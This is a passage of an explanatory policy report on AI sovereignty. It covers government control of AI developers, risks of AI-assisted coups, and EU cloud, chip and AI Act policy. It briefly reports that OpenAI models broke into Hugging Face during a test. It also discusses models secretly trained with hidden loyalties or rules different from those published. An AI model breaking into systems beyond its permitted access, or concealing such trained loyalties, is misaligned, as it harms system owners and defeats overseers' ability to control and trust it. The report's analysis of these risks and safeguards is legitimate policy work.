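The AI researcher Gary Marcus, a critic of the large developers, told a US Senate hearing in May 2023 that whoever chooses a model's training data gains a subtle influence over society, and that a few companies could come to shape what people believe. His warning applies to governments that own developers as well as to companies. He wanted a neutral, international research body modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, which would differ from a developer run by one government.

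Private owners have already given people reason to worry. In July 2025 users found that Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. In 2022 Musk declined a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite service near Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. This was a military decision, and voters had no way to remove him for it. Davidson and colleagues also count the leaders of AI projects among the people most likely to plot a coup, alongside heads of state and military officials.

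A chief executive, though, lacks the police, prisons and army that a president already has, and would have to defeat the state or secretly gain control of its systems. Private owners would be the greater danger if one company moved far ahead of the others and the armed forces came to depend on models that the government could not properly inspect. While several developers have similar models, customers can switch and the government can make inspections a condition of its contracts. Under these conditions, which roughly hold today, a single state project is more dangerous to freedom than private ownership. This judgement concerns merging the developers under the executive branch and hardly applies to a small public stake.

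### What a determined president could undo

Davidson and colleagues recommend training models to refuse to help with coups, auditing them for hidden loyalties, and buying military AI from several suppliers so that nobody controls enough of it to seize power. They concede that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, but hope that introducing them early would stop the opportunity from arising.

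Under Anthropic's published principles, Claude should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately, though the principles do not fully cover the company's specialised models. A government owner could easily undo such rules. It could rewrite them before training the next version, or publish one set and train the army's model on another. The appeals court's ruling also creates a problem for private developers. If the Pentagon can treat a supplier's control over its model as manipulation regardless of motive, it might also treat training a model to refuse certain orders as manipulation.

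Auditors could discover a secret change, but only if the president couldn't dismiss them or keep them out. In January 2025 Trump fired about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate wrongdoing inside federal agencies. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. The Supreme Court also let him remove members of several independent agencies in 2025 while their lawsuits continued, which suggests that a president might be able to remove members of the commission that would manage Sanders's fund. An auditor that answers to Congress, like the Government Accountability Office, would be harder to remove, but it would still need the executive's cooperation to examine a classified model.

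Congress could write Anthropic's two restrictions into law, and a president could not then repeal them alone. Congress would be wise to do this in the same act that created a state developer, because a president could veto limits proposed later, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Congress can also refuse to fund a project, though this is less likely when the president's party controls Congress.

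The courts have done better than this might suggest. Lin blocked the measures against Anthropic 17 days after it sued, and the government complied. But in April the appeals court was reluctant to interfere with military procurement during a war. Courts also need somebody to bring a case. In 2013 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a surveillance programme because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was likely to monitor them. Anthropic had been notified of its punishment by letter and could afford lawyers, but a state-owned developer would be very unlikely to sue its owner.

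A president would find it harder to get rid of several independent developers. Merging them would probably require Congress to act, and the public would notice. Competition keeps the best models from belonging to one group and gives staff who object somewhere else to work. It does not guarantee that any developer will refuse an improper request, as OpenAI's quick deal showed, and a president can frighten the others by punishing one.

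Non-voting public shares would not let the president appoint directors, but they would not prevent another blacklisting or export order. Of these safeguards, independent developers and the courts would probably resist a determined executive the longest. They also support each other, because an independent company can sue.

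## What is Europe doing to reduce its dependence on foreign AI?

American judges may restrain a president who misuses AI at home, but they offer little protection to European governments that rely on American models, so the European Union is trying to reduce that reliance. Its executive, the European Commission, has proposed two laws, which are still drafts, and offered public money for seven very large data centres, which are still being planned. On 2 December 2026 it also joined seven governments in launching a research laboratory.

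### How dependent Europe is

European companies' share of the EU's cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered, according to the European Commission's draft *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). The draft also reports that three foreign companies control more than 70% of the market. The market grew quickly over those years, so European providers may have sold more even as their share fell.

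The EU wants to earn 20% of the world's chip revenue by 2030, but its share rose only from 8.6% in 2021 to 8.8% in 2025, according to the European Commission's annual progress report, *State of the Digital Decade 2026* (2026). At that rate, the EU would need more than two centuries to reach its target. Even the current share overstates its position in AI, because much of the revenue comes from chips for cars and factories. Europe's main strength in chips is the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced ones. ASML gives Europe some bargaining power but does not supply it with AI processors.

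The Commission puts the EU's share of global data-centre capacity at 20%. That capacity includes ordinary storage and web hosting, so the figure is a poor guide to Europe's share of the compute used for frontier models.

The Commission says the EU depends heavily on "a handful of non-EU providers" for AI models, but gives no percentage. This dependence probably grows as more companies use AI. About 20% of EU businesses used it in 2025, up from 7.7% in 2021. Europe's best-known AI developer is Mistral, a Paris company that makes the chatbot Le Chat. McNeil (2026), in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, reports that Mistral runs one of the EU's largest AI data centres but has not kept pace with OpenAI or DeepSeek.

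### The June package

The Commission published its Tech Sovereignty package on 3 June 2026, nine days before the June 2026 directive, so it was not a response to the loss of Anthropic's models. However, the Commission had already warned that "unilateral decisions by third-country actors" could interrupt services. The package contains two proposed laws, the Cloud and AI Development Act and the Chips Act 2.0, as well as a strategy for open-source software and a plan for AI in the energy system.

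The Cloud and AI Development Act is partly meant to make data centres easier to build. The Commission wants to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. Governments would mark out "acceleration zones" where builders could get permits faster and deal with a single office. The Commission admits that the Act cannot fix high electricity prices. McNeil says electricity can cost two or three times as much in the EU as in the United States or China. The Act would also help selected frontier AI projects obtain computing time.

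The more contentious part concerns what governments buy. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026), a legal analysis, expects the most consequential element to be a system of four "assurance levels" for cloud services sold to public bodies. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set out the conditions. These are the main ones for the first three levels:

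| Level | Foreign-controlled providers | Main conditions | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allowed, through a company established in the EU | Equipment and customer data normally stay in the EU | The provider, whose evidence a national authority reviews |
| 2 | Allowed, if they can show that foreign control does no harm | Staff also work in the EU; nobody uses customers' data to train foreign AI | An independent auditor |
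| 3 | Excluded, unless the Commission has approved their home country | Staff are EU citizens | An independent auditor |

Level 4 is the highest and is meant for the most critical public activities, such as defence.

Even level 1 has one condition about foreign governments. A provider's home country must not require it to report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited the flaws. This seems aimed at China, which has required companies to report such flaws within two days since 2021.

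American companies would find level 2 much harder to meet. A foreign-controlled provider must show that its owner and its home government cannot read customers' data, interrupt the service or make the provider enforce sanctions that European law does not recognise. In 2025, after the United States sanctioned the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, the Associated Press reported that he had lost his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself.

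Microsoft's German subsidiary would probably struggle to prove that its parent company would defy the US government. Some auditors might instead accept technical separation, with European staff holding the encryption keys and able to run the service alone, but stricter ones might not. The provider pays for the audit, though the draft bars auditors with recent business ties to the provider. The number of American services that reach level 2 could depend as much on the auditors as on the wording of the draft.

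For level 3, the Commission could approve a country only if it passed six tests. The country must protect personal data adequately, keep its market open to European cloud providers and give them equal access to public contracts. It must also have no measures that conflict with EU rules on access to non-personal data, could force a provider to disrupt its service, or "impede the provision of state-of-the-art technologies". The United States would have trouble with several of these tests because of the CLOUD Act and its export controls. The June 2026 directive was the kind of measure the last test describes, although it applied to a model developer and not a cloud company. Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, which the Commission consulted while preparing the Act, look like better candidates.

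The criteria cover software but expressly leave out hardware. A French-owned cloud service could therefore qualify at any level while running entirely on Nvidia chips. The exclusion is realistic, since Europe makes no equivalent chips, but even a service at the highest level could depend on an American export licence when it needs new machines.

### What public bodies would have to buy

Within a year of the Act's entry into force, each government would have to identify the public activities that help preserve "public order", for example in policing, defence or energy, and choose level 2, 3 or 4 for each. The Commission could overrule a choice it considered too low. Public bodies carrying out those activities could then buy only services at the chosen level, and would have up to 12 months to switch if their current provider did not qualify. The rest of the public sector could use level 1.

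Buyers could also ignore the levels if no suitable service existed, if a similar tender in the past year had attracted no suitable bids, or if the cost would be disproportionate. Private banks and hospitals would not have to assess their cloud services unless the Commission later extended the rules to them.

A separate rule would require public bodies buying innovative cloud services or AI to give bidders some credit for using European software, hardware or research. However, these criteria must be "ancillary and not decisive". It is unclear how a Spanish city, for example, should choose between two AI assistants if the bids were equal apart from their use of European technology.

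The Act needs the approval of both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments. The Parliament's research service still listed it as legislation in progress on 18 November in its briefing *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). A week earlier, members of the Parliament said the Act should give Europe more control over essential technologies and help its own industry compete, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026). Inside Global Tech expects the assurance levels to be one of the main points of dispute between the two institutions.

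Even if adopted, the Act would take time to have an effect. If it entered into force at the end of 2027, the first risk assessments would be due at the end of 2028, and some ministries could keep their old providers until the end of 2029.

### Chips

The Chips Act 2.0 would build on a 2023 law that made it easier for governments to subsidise chip factories. The Commission credits that law with 13 major investment announcements totalling €32 billion. But companies do not always build the factories they announce. In July 2025 Intel cancelled a plant in Magdeburg, Germany, on which it had planned to spend about €30 billion.

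The new proposal is meant to support advanced chip production in the EU, make supply chains more resilient, and create demand by bringing chipmakers together with the industries that buy chips. Europe has been more welcoming to foreign companies in chips than in the cloud because it needs their expertise. In 2024 the Commission approved €5 billion of German aid for a factory in Dresden that TSMC is building with three European partners. The factory will mostly supply carmakers and other industrial customers, and its technology is several generations behind what leading AI chips require.

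The Chips Act 2.0 also needs approval from the Parliament and the Council. The first Chips Act took 19 months from proposal to entry into force. At the same pace, the second would take effect in January 2028.

### Factories and gigafactories

The EU has a network of 19 "AI factories", public computing centres that offer time on their machines to researchers, start-ups and small companies. Upgrades to this network are slow. *AMD Wins €387.8M Europe AI Supercomputer Deal* (Hart, 2026) describes one example, LUMI-AI, a supercomputer for Kajaani in Finland with ten times the AI capacity of the machine already there. The tender opened in May 2025, the contract followed on 31 August 2026, and the computer is due in the second half of 2027.

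The planned gigafactories would be much larger, each with at least 100,000 advanced AI chips and about four times the power of the EU's current AI data centres. McNeil reports that the Commission opened the bidding on 30 July 2026, offering €10 billion of public money for seven sites and hoping to attract another €20 billion from private investors. The combined €30 billion would come to about €4.3 billion ($4.9 billion) per site, which is near the top of the range that Woodward and Rogoyski give for a cluster of this size.

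The budget is plausible only if the private money arrives, since the public share alone would pay for two sites. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, noted at the launch that only about €1 billion was committed and that the chips would still be American. A gigafactory would protect its users if an American cloud company withdrew its service. If Washington stopped chip exports, the gigafactory could keep running the chips it already had, though these age quickly.

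EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November. The news agency Xinhua reported in *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness* (2026) that Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, confirmed the gigafactory plan and said Europe would need at least €500 billion for its wider goal of technological sovereignty. That is almost 17 times the gigafactories' planned cost.

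On 30 November the EU's special envoy for industrial AI presented a blueprint to the Commission. Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026) summarises its demands as simpler rules, faster certification and more investment. According to EUbusiness, the envoy also wants to raise Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15% by 2030 and to concentrate on sectors such as health, manufacturing and robotics. The 15% presumably refers to AI computing, since the Commission already credits the EU with 20% of data-centre capacity.

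The envoy's deadline is too early for the Commission's timetable. The eighteen months run from the end of November 2026 to May 2028. By then the Chips Act 2.0 might be a few months old, and the Cloud and AI Development Act would probably not yet have made any ministry change its provider. If the envoy is right about the urgency, money and permits will matter more in that period than either law. The focus on industry is easier to defend, because Europe has strong manufacturers and hospitals that can use AI whether or not it leads in general-purpose models.

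### A laboratory for seven countries

The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) is the newest of these projects and the only one designed mainly for research. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland started it with the European Commission and launched it at a summit in Paris. The French presidency's press release, *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), describes a non-profit laboratory that will practise open science. The laboratory is meant for work that is too long-term for venture capital and needs more computing power and engineering than a university can provide.

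EFAI is to start with more than €1 billion. Its private founders have pledged €800 million over five years. They include Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German retail group that owns Lidl, and the American chip designer AMD. AMD also supplies the chips for LUMI-AI and would benefit from having researchers who do not rely on Nvidia, though an American founder is a little odd for a project about European sovereignty.

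The participating countries also plan to provide 100 million hours of chip time a year for five years. This is equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously, roughly a ninth as many as the smallest planned gigafactory would have. Researchers could run serious experiments on that many chips, though they would have to share them between projects.

EFAI aims to go "beyond large language models", the type of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, so it is betting that the next important advance will come from other methods. If today's methods remain the best, the laboratory may produce good science and new companies without giving Lisbon a replacement for the model it rents. Publishing its research openly is also a risk, because American and Chinese developers can read it and try to hire the researchers. The founders hope that a well-equipped laboratory will persuade them to stay in Europe.

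The legal work on EFAI, which will use a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, is unfinished. This legal form lets several member states run a digital project together, and the Commission has promised to speed up the approvals. At the same summit, eight European groups, including Mistral, Airbus and BMW, promised to develop AI faster. Euronews' *Eight European groups join forces at Paris Tech Creators Summit* (2026) reports that their projects could generate up to €150 billion a year, which is optimistic for plans at this stage.

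### Should governments buy European?

Under these measures, governments would subsidise data centres and chip factories, pay for research and buy services, but developers such as Mistral would stay in private hands. EU law would not forbid nationalisation, because the treaties let each member state choose between public and private ownership. But the French state would gain little security by buying Mistral, because the company is already under French jurisdiction and would still need foreign chips. European governments have more influence as customers than as owners, but they disagree about how to use it.

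The dispute is older than the June package. The EU has been trying since 2019 to agree on a security certificate for cloud services. *Toward European Digital Sovereignty* (Chimits, Lebaudy and Vauchelle, 2026) describes how France argued for criteria that would in effect have excluded the big American providers, while the Netherlands, Sweden, Finland and Ireland worked to weaken them, and the certificate stalled. The four countries had a security argument too, because American companies currently offer the best protection against Chinese and Russian hackers. A government that moved its records to a weaker European service might make them safer from a US court order but easier for Russian intelligence to steal.

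Positions have since moved closer. At a summit in Berlin in November 2025, the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, publicly sided with President Macron in favouring European suppliers, which Germany had long resisted. The Dutch became willing to discuss a minimum share of European cloud services in government systems, though not the fully European model that France wanted. The assurance levels resemble a compromise between these camps, since they admit American companies at the lowest levels and mostly exclude them at the highest.

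Supporters of a European preference argue that local companies will not invest in better services without reliable customers. Governments are large, dependable buyers, and their contracts could give a European cloud provider the income to expand. Chimits and colleagues add that European states are spending billions to rely less on the American military, and that it makes little sense to leave the digital systems behind their forces and economies exposed. They accept that European services may at first cost more and work less well. In a 2026 EU survey, 58% of respondents said they would switch to a European digital provider even at a slightly higher cost, though people often say they will pay more and then don't.

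The risk of US retaliation is a serious objection to favouring European providers in cloud contracts. In December 2025 the Trump administration publicly named SAP, Mistral, Siemens, Capgemini and Spotify as possible targets of trade measures. But it made that threat in a dispute over Europe's existing digital rules, before the Commission had proposed any such preference. Dropping the preference would remove one cause of conflict but give European companies little assurance against retaliation.

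The technology industry is divided over the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act. Peters (2026), writing for a trade association whose members include Amazon and Google, calls it discriminatory in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*. *Cloud AI Development Act*, by the German digital industry association Bitkom, welcomes the proposal but asks for levels that match the sensitivity of each use and for openness to trusted partners.

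Other critics think the Act is too weak. Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, a report with Zuzanna Warso for the advocacy group Open Future, argues that it is more likely to preserve the status quo than to open the market. One reason is that the stricter levels apply only to activities that preserve "public order". The Commission probably chose this phrase because the World Trade Organization's agreement on public procurement lets governments depart from equal treatment when public order requires it. The wording may help the Act survive a legal challenge, but it leaves much ordinary public business, such as a town's email or a university's data storage, at level 1, where the American companies can compete as before.

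Irion's criticism is convincing if the purpose is to build a European industry. A preference for European suppliers that covers a small part of public spending, and that buyers can opt out of when costs are too high, will not finance a rival to Amazon. The Act makes more sense as insurance for a limited number of services, such as police records or the control of power grids, where an interruption would do great harm. European companies can already provide storage and basic computing for many of these services. They have much less to offer a ministry that wants the most capable AI model, and a strict preference for European suppliers would mean a much greater loss of quality in that case.

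## How does European regulation shape the models built there?

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever it trained the model, so OpenAI has the same duties there as Mistral. The Act, which became law in August 2024, requires developers to respect copyright and disclose how they built a model, and it adds safety duties for the most powerful models. A few small European developers have designed models around these rules. The large companies have done less, and the Commission could not penalise them until August 2026.

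### What a developer has to do

The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the rules counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> computing operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model with about a billion weights can reach that level, so the rules cover models far smaller than those at the frontier. A company that adapts another company's model becomes responsible for it under these rules only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute. A Dutch bank that trains a model slightly further to answer customers' questions would fall below that threshold.

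The European Commission's *Article 53*, an annotated text of the law, sets out the basic duties. Developers must keep technical documentation for regulators, explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. EU copyright law lets developers collect text and images from the web unless the owner has opted out, so the policy must include a way to find and obey opt-outs. The summary follows an official template, which includes a list of the websites that supplied the most data, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The summary does not list individual works, so novelists cannot use it to look up their own books.

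If a model's training uses more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the Act presumes that it poses a "systemic risk", meaning that its failure or misuse could do harm across the EU. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips would pass this threshold in about three days of training. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and can argue that the model is less capable than its training suggests. The Commission can also classify models below the threshold as systemic risks. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* also requires the developer to test the model (including by attacking it), reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the weights and data centres.

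| Duty | Open-source model below 10<sup>25</sup> | Other model below 10<sup>25</sup> | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation for regulators and business customers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Testing, incident reports and security | No | No | Yes |

### The code of practice and the first enforcement

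The Act leaves much of the detail to a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter makes developers assess four risks in particular: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and large-scale manipulation. It also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, starting at two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure.

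The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21 companies that have signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The Commission updates the page as signatures change, and Euronews counted 26 companies among the first to sign in August 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and no Chinese developer is on the list. Companies that haven't signed have the same legal duties but must convince the Commission in some other way that they comply.

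The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into line. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can examine a model, restrict access to it, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure matters most to small companies, because a start-up with a turnover of €30 million could in theory be fined half its turnover, though the fine has to be proportionate.

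The EU can use these powers to keep a model out of Europe but not to make a developer sell there, so they would not have helped against the June 2026 directive.

The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). A difficult case had already arisen in July, when OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, according to Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet. In October, Euronews described lab incidents as the first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter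 #115* (Uuk, 2026) described the Commission as questioning OpenAI and Anthropic. The reporting duty is not yet working if an office with powers to inspect models learns about incidents from the news.

Compliance with the simpler duty to publish a summary of training data is also patchy. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) presents a method for grading the summaries on transparency and usefulness. By December 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, which uses this method, listed 80 summaries and 46 models that seemed to need one but had none. The best grades went to small open developers, such as the French company Pleias. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's Fable 5 got C and D+. Mistral's models got C for both, so being European does not by itself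 make a commercial developer more open.

### What the simplification law changed

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. The part on AI became *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026. It left the duties of general-purpose model developers almost unchanged and, according to the law firm Steptoe, did not postpone them.

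The main change was a delay for "high-risk" systems, which include AI that helps make hiring, lending and policing decisions. Their developers and users now have until December 2027 to comply, instead of August 2026. The deadline is August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices. According to the new law, missing technical standards and late national preparations had made the burden "heavier than expected". The law also loosened the duty to train staff in using AI, and gave the AI Office responsibility for most applications, such as ChatGPT, that developers build on their own models.

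The law became stricter in one respect. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned systems that make child abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers general image generators if such output is foreseeable and the developer has not taken reasonable steps to prevent it.

The rest of the November package concerns data and privacy. The Commission proposed to state explicitly that developers can rely on "legitimate interest" to train on personal data, which they already do with some legal uncertainty. This would probably help a company like Mistral more than the delay, which mainly helps businesses that put AI into products.

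### Apertus: a model designed to comply

Switzerland is outside the EU, but its two federal technology institutes and national supercomputing centre built Apertus to meet the AI Act's rules on data. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. The team published the weights, the code and the scripts for rebuilding the training data.

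Websites can use a small file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, to stay away. Developers who obey these files usually check them only when they collect a page. The Apertus team applied the January 2025 versions to pages collected as far back as 2013, so if a newspaper had blocked AI crawlers by January 2025, the team also deleted articles collected from it in earlier years. It checked up to a million of the largest English-language sites and as many in other languages. This removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the rest. If the team could not find a site's file, it assumed the site had no objection, so the method did not require consent.

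The team handled personal data more crudely. Software replaced email addresses, internet addresses and bank account numbers with neutral markers, but did not look for names, home addresses or medical details. To stop the model from reproducing its training text, the team used the Goldfish objective, a technique that leaves about 2% of the tokens out of what the model learns to predict, so that it has trouble reproducing a passage exactly. The team tested this by planting extracts from out-of-copyright books in the training data, and the model did not reproduce them even when they had appeared 128 times.

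The Apertus team trained its model on text in 1,811 languages, and about 40% of the data is not in English. The model may not handle all of these languages well, because the team kept each one at roughly its natural share of the web, where many have very little text. For the later training that teaches a model to hold a conversation, the team had data in 149 languages, including Romansh, Switzerland's smallest national language.

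By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token, so the larger model took about 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, operations. That puts Apertus well above the threshold for a general-purpose model but below the one for systemic risk, and its open licence exempts it from the documentation duties. Apertus shows that a developer can meet the Act's rules on copyright and data at this scale, but it provides no evidence about the safety duties, which would be the expensive part for a European frontier developer.

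Even a willing developer can publish incomplete documentation. In August 2026 the AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) graded the new version's data summary C and C+, because the summary disclosed that the team had used crawlers but didn't explain how. The lab's current overview gives the summary B+ and A+.

### How well it works

Some users called the first version of Apertus unusable. Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reports more than four million downloads after a year, but only about 70 outside deployments known to the project. In the same article, Federico Magnolfi, who works for a Swiss company that uses Apertus, estimates that the model was about two years behind the best American ones at launch. In the team's own tests, the 70-billion-weight version scored well below open-weight models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning.

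The model is strongest at translation. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate official documents, including sensitive papers in many languages from its migration office. But part of the appeal is that the canton can run the model itself, which keeps the documents private. Any good open-weight model would offer the same privacy, including a Chinese one whose developer ignored every opt-out.

Version 1.5 of Apertus, released on 24 July 2026, can also work with images and sound. Liip, a Zurich software agency, installed it the next day in a test version of a chatbot that answers questions about the city. According to Swissinfo, Liip found the answers more useful than before, but Apertus still trailed commercial models at sticking to the sources provided. The main version of the chatbot runs on GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, so Apertus was not competing with a frontier model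 there. Imanol Schlag, one of the leaders of Apertus, says in an announcement by the supercomputing centre CSCS (2026) that it was never meant to compete with frontier models.

OpenEuroLLM is the nearest equivalent inside the EU. About 20 universities, companies and computing centres started it in February 2025, coordinated by Charles University in Prague. They plan a family of open models that comply with EU law and cover all 24 official EU languages, plus those of countries hoping to join. Its first releases were small, single-language test models, which help researchers compare training data but show little about what a full model could do. The budget is €37.4 million over three years, roughly 1% of the price of a frontier cluster, though members also get time on public supercomputers. With so many partners and so little money, the project is more likely to produce good tools for smaller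 languages such as Maltese or Latvian than a rival to Claude.

### What European governments may not do

The AI Act also restricts governments, though mostly in how they use AI. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), the original Act, bans scoring people by their social behaviour where this leads to unjustified treatment, using only someone's personality or profile to predict that they will commit a crime, and building facial-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting faces from the internet or security cameras. These bans have applied since February 2025 and would outlaw some Chinese policing of the kind that Beraja and colleagues studied.

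Police may not use live facial recognition in public places except to find missing people or kidnapping victims, prevent an imminent attack, or locate suspects in serious crimes. National law must allow each use, and a judge or independent authority must approve it beforehand. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. Using facial recognition on recorded footage is not banned but counts as high-risk, so the safeguards for it, including a similar approval, start only in December 2027. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the delay covers law enforcement. Systems that public authorities already use by then have until August 2030 to comply, so a police force that buys face-search software in 2027 could use it for almost three years without meeting the new standards.

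Hungary tested these limits in 2025, when it banned Pride marches and let the police use facial recognition to identify people who took part in banned assemblies. Attending a march is not one of the serious crimes for which the Act allows live recognition. But a government can claim that its police only compare photographs later, and a marcher has no way of knowing when the police made the comparison.

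The exemption for national security is a much larger gap. The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an intelligence service or a private contractor. If a European developer refused its defence ministry, as Anthropic refused the Pentagon, it could not rely on the Act to defend its refusal. Anthropic could not rely on an American equivalent either.

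Other European law fills part of the gap. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, requires a legal basis for using personal data and restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects on people. A separate law allows police to process biometric data only when strictly necessary. Neither covers national security, but the European Convention on Human Rights does. In 2021 its court ruled that Britain's mass interception of communications lacked adequate safeguards. The EU's Court of Justice has also ruled that governments cannot make telecom companies keep everyone's data indefinitely on national security grounds.

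But courts and regulators usually act after the damage is done. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud with the help of a risk-scoring system that used nationality. When the data protection regulator fined the authority €2.75 million in 2021, families had been in debt for years. Under the AI Act, each member state decides whether its public bodies can be fined. National authorities also supervise systems that police forces make themselves. Yicai reports that by March 2026 only eight countries had told the Commission whom to contact about enforcement.

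If a European government nationalised a developer, the AI Act would still apply to its civilian models, but protection in its intelligence work would come almost entirely from human rights law and national courts.

### Does regulation hold European developers back?

Many companies say European regulation affects the models built there. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the company would not sign the code of practice because Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to suspend parts of the Act for two years, among them the duties for general-purpose models. Mistral signed the code anyway. Companies have an obvious interest in lighter rules, but Meta had already acted on its concerns in 2024, when it kept some of its image-reading models out of the EU, citing uncertainty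 about the rules.

The best measurements concern the GDPR, because the AI Act is too new. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) compared European and American customers of a large cloud company. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the European companies stored 26% less data than comparable American ones and did 15% less computing. These were ordinary businesses, and they may have stopped storing some data that they should never have kept. Still, companies that store less data and do less computing are worse customers for a European AI industry.

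For frontier developers, other causes look more important. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, argues in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024) that Europe fell behind because of its divided market, shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and difficulty attracting talent. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness is much more critical of EU regulation, but its evidence on funding is similar. It found that EU companies received 6% of the world's funding for AI start-ups, compared with 61% for American companies, and that almost 30% of the start-ups founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 that reached a value of $1 billion had moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States.

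The timing suggests that the AI Act did not cause Europe's lag in AI. Europe was already behind when OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, nearly three years before the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied. Britain and Switzerland have no equivalent law, and neither has a domestically owned frontier developer. But both have data protection laws much like the GDPR, so comparing them with the EU reveals little about the effect of privacy rules.

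Apertus offers a more direct test of how obeying copyright opt-outs affects a model's performance. Swissinfo quotes Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which adapted the model, as saying that a truly open developer has to give up some data and performance suffers as a result. For *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan and colleagues, 2025), some of the researchers behind Apertus trained small models with and without data from sites that had opted out. Leaving out the data caused almost no loss of general knowledge but a decline in specialised fields such as medicine, where a few publishers own much of the best material. That could explain a weakness in medical questions but hardly a two-year gap. Apertus also trained on at most 4,096 chips, about 4% of a frontier cluster.

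American developers also face legal risk over their data. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated books. Anthropic could afford it, but a settlement of that size would put most European developers out of business.

Regulation puts smaller companies at a disadvantage, because a legal department costs about the same whether a model earns €10 million or €10 billion. The exemptions for open models reduce this problem for models trained with fewer than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, but a European company that trained a model above that threshold would have to meet the full safety duties just when it was spending most on chips. Testing and paperwork would still be a small part of the cost of a model that needs a cluster costing billions. Repealing the AI Act would save such a company some money and perhaps some months, but it would still have to find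 investors, customers in two dozen languages, and affordable electricity.

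## Should Europe build its own frontier models or secure access to others'?

In autumn 2026, European politicians and technology executives argued publicly about whether Europe should keep trying to build frontier models. On 16 September, Ursula von der Leyen told the European Parliament, "We do not need to be the ones who develop the frontier technology" to get the greatest value from it. A year earlier, she had called European AI essential to Europe's independence. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) describes the new position as a major shift. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, replied on 15 October with an essay titled "Build or surrender".

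Von der Leyen and Mensch disagree less than that title suggests. She still wants more computing capacity in Europe, and the Commission has since helped launch the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). But unlike Mensch, she no longer thinks Europe has to match the leading American models.

### Who would keep the money

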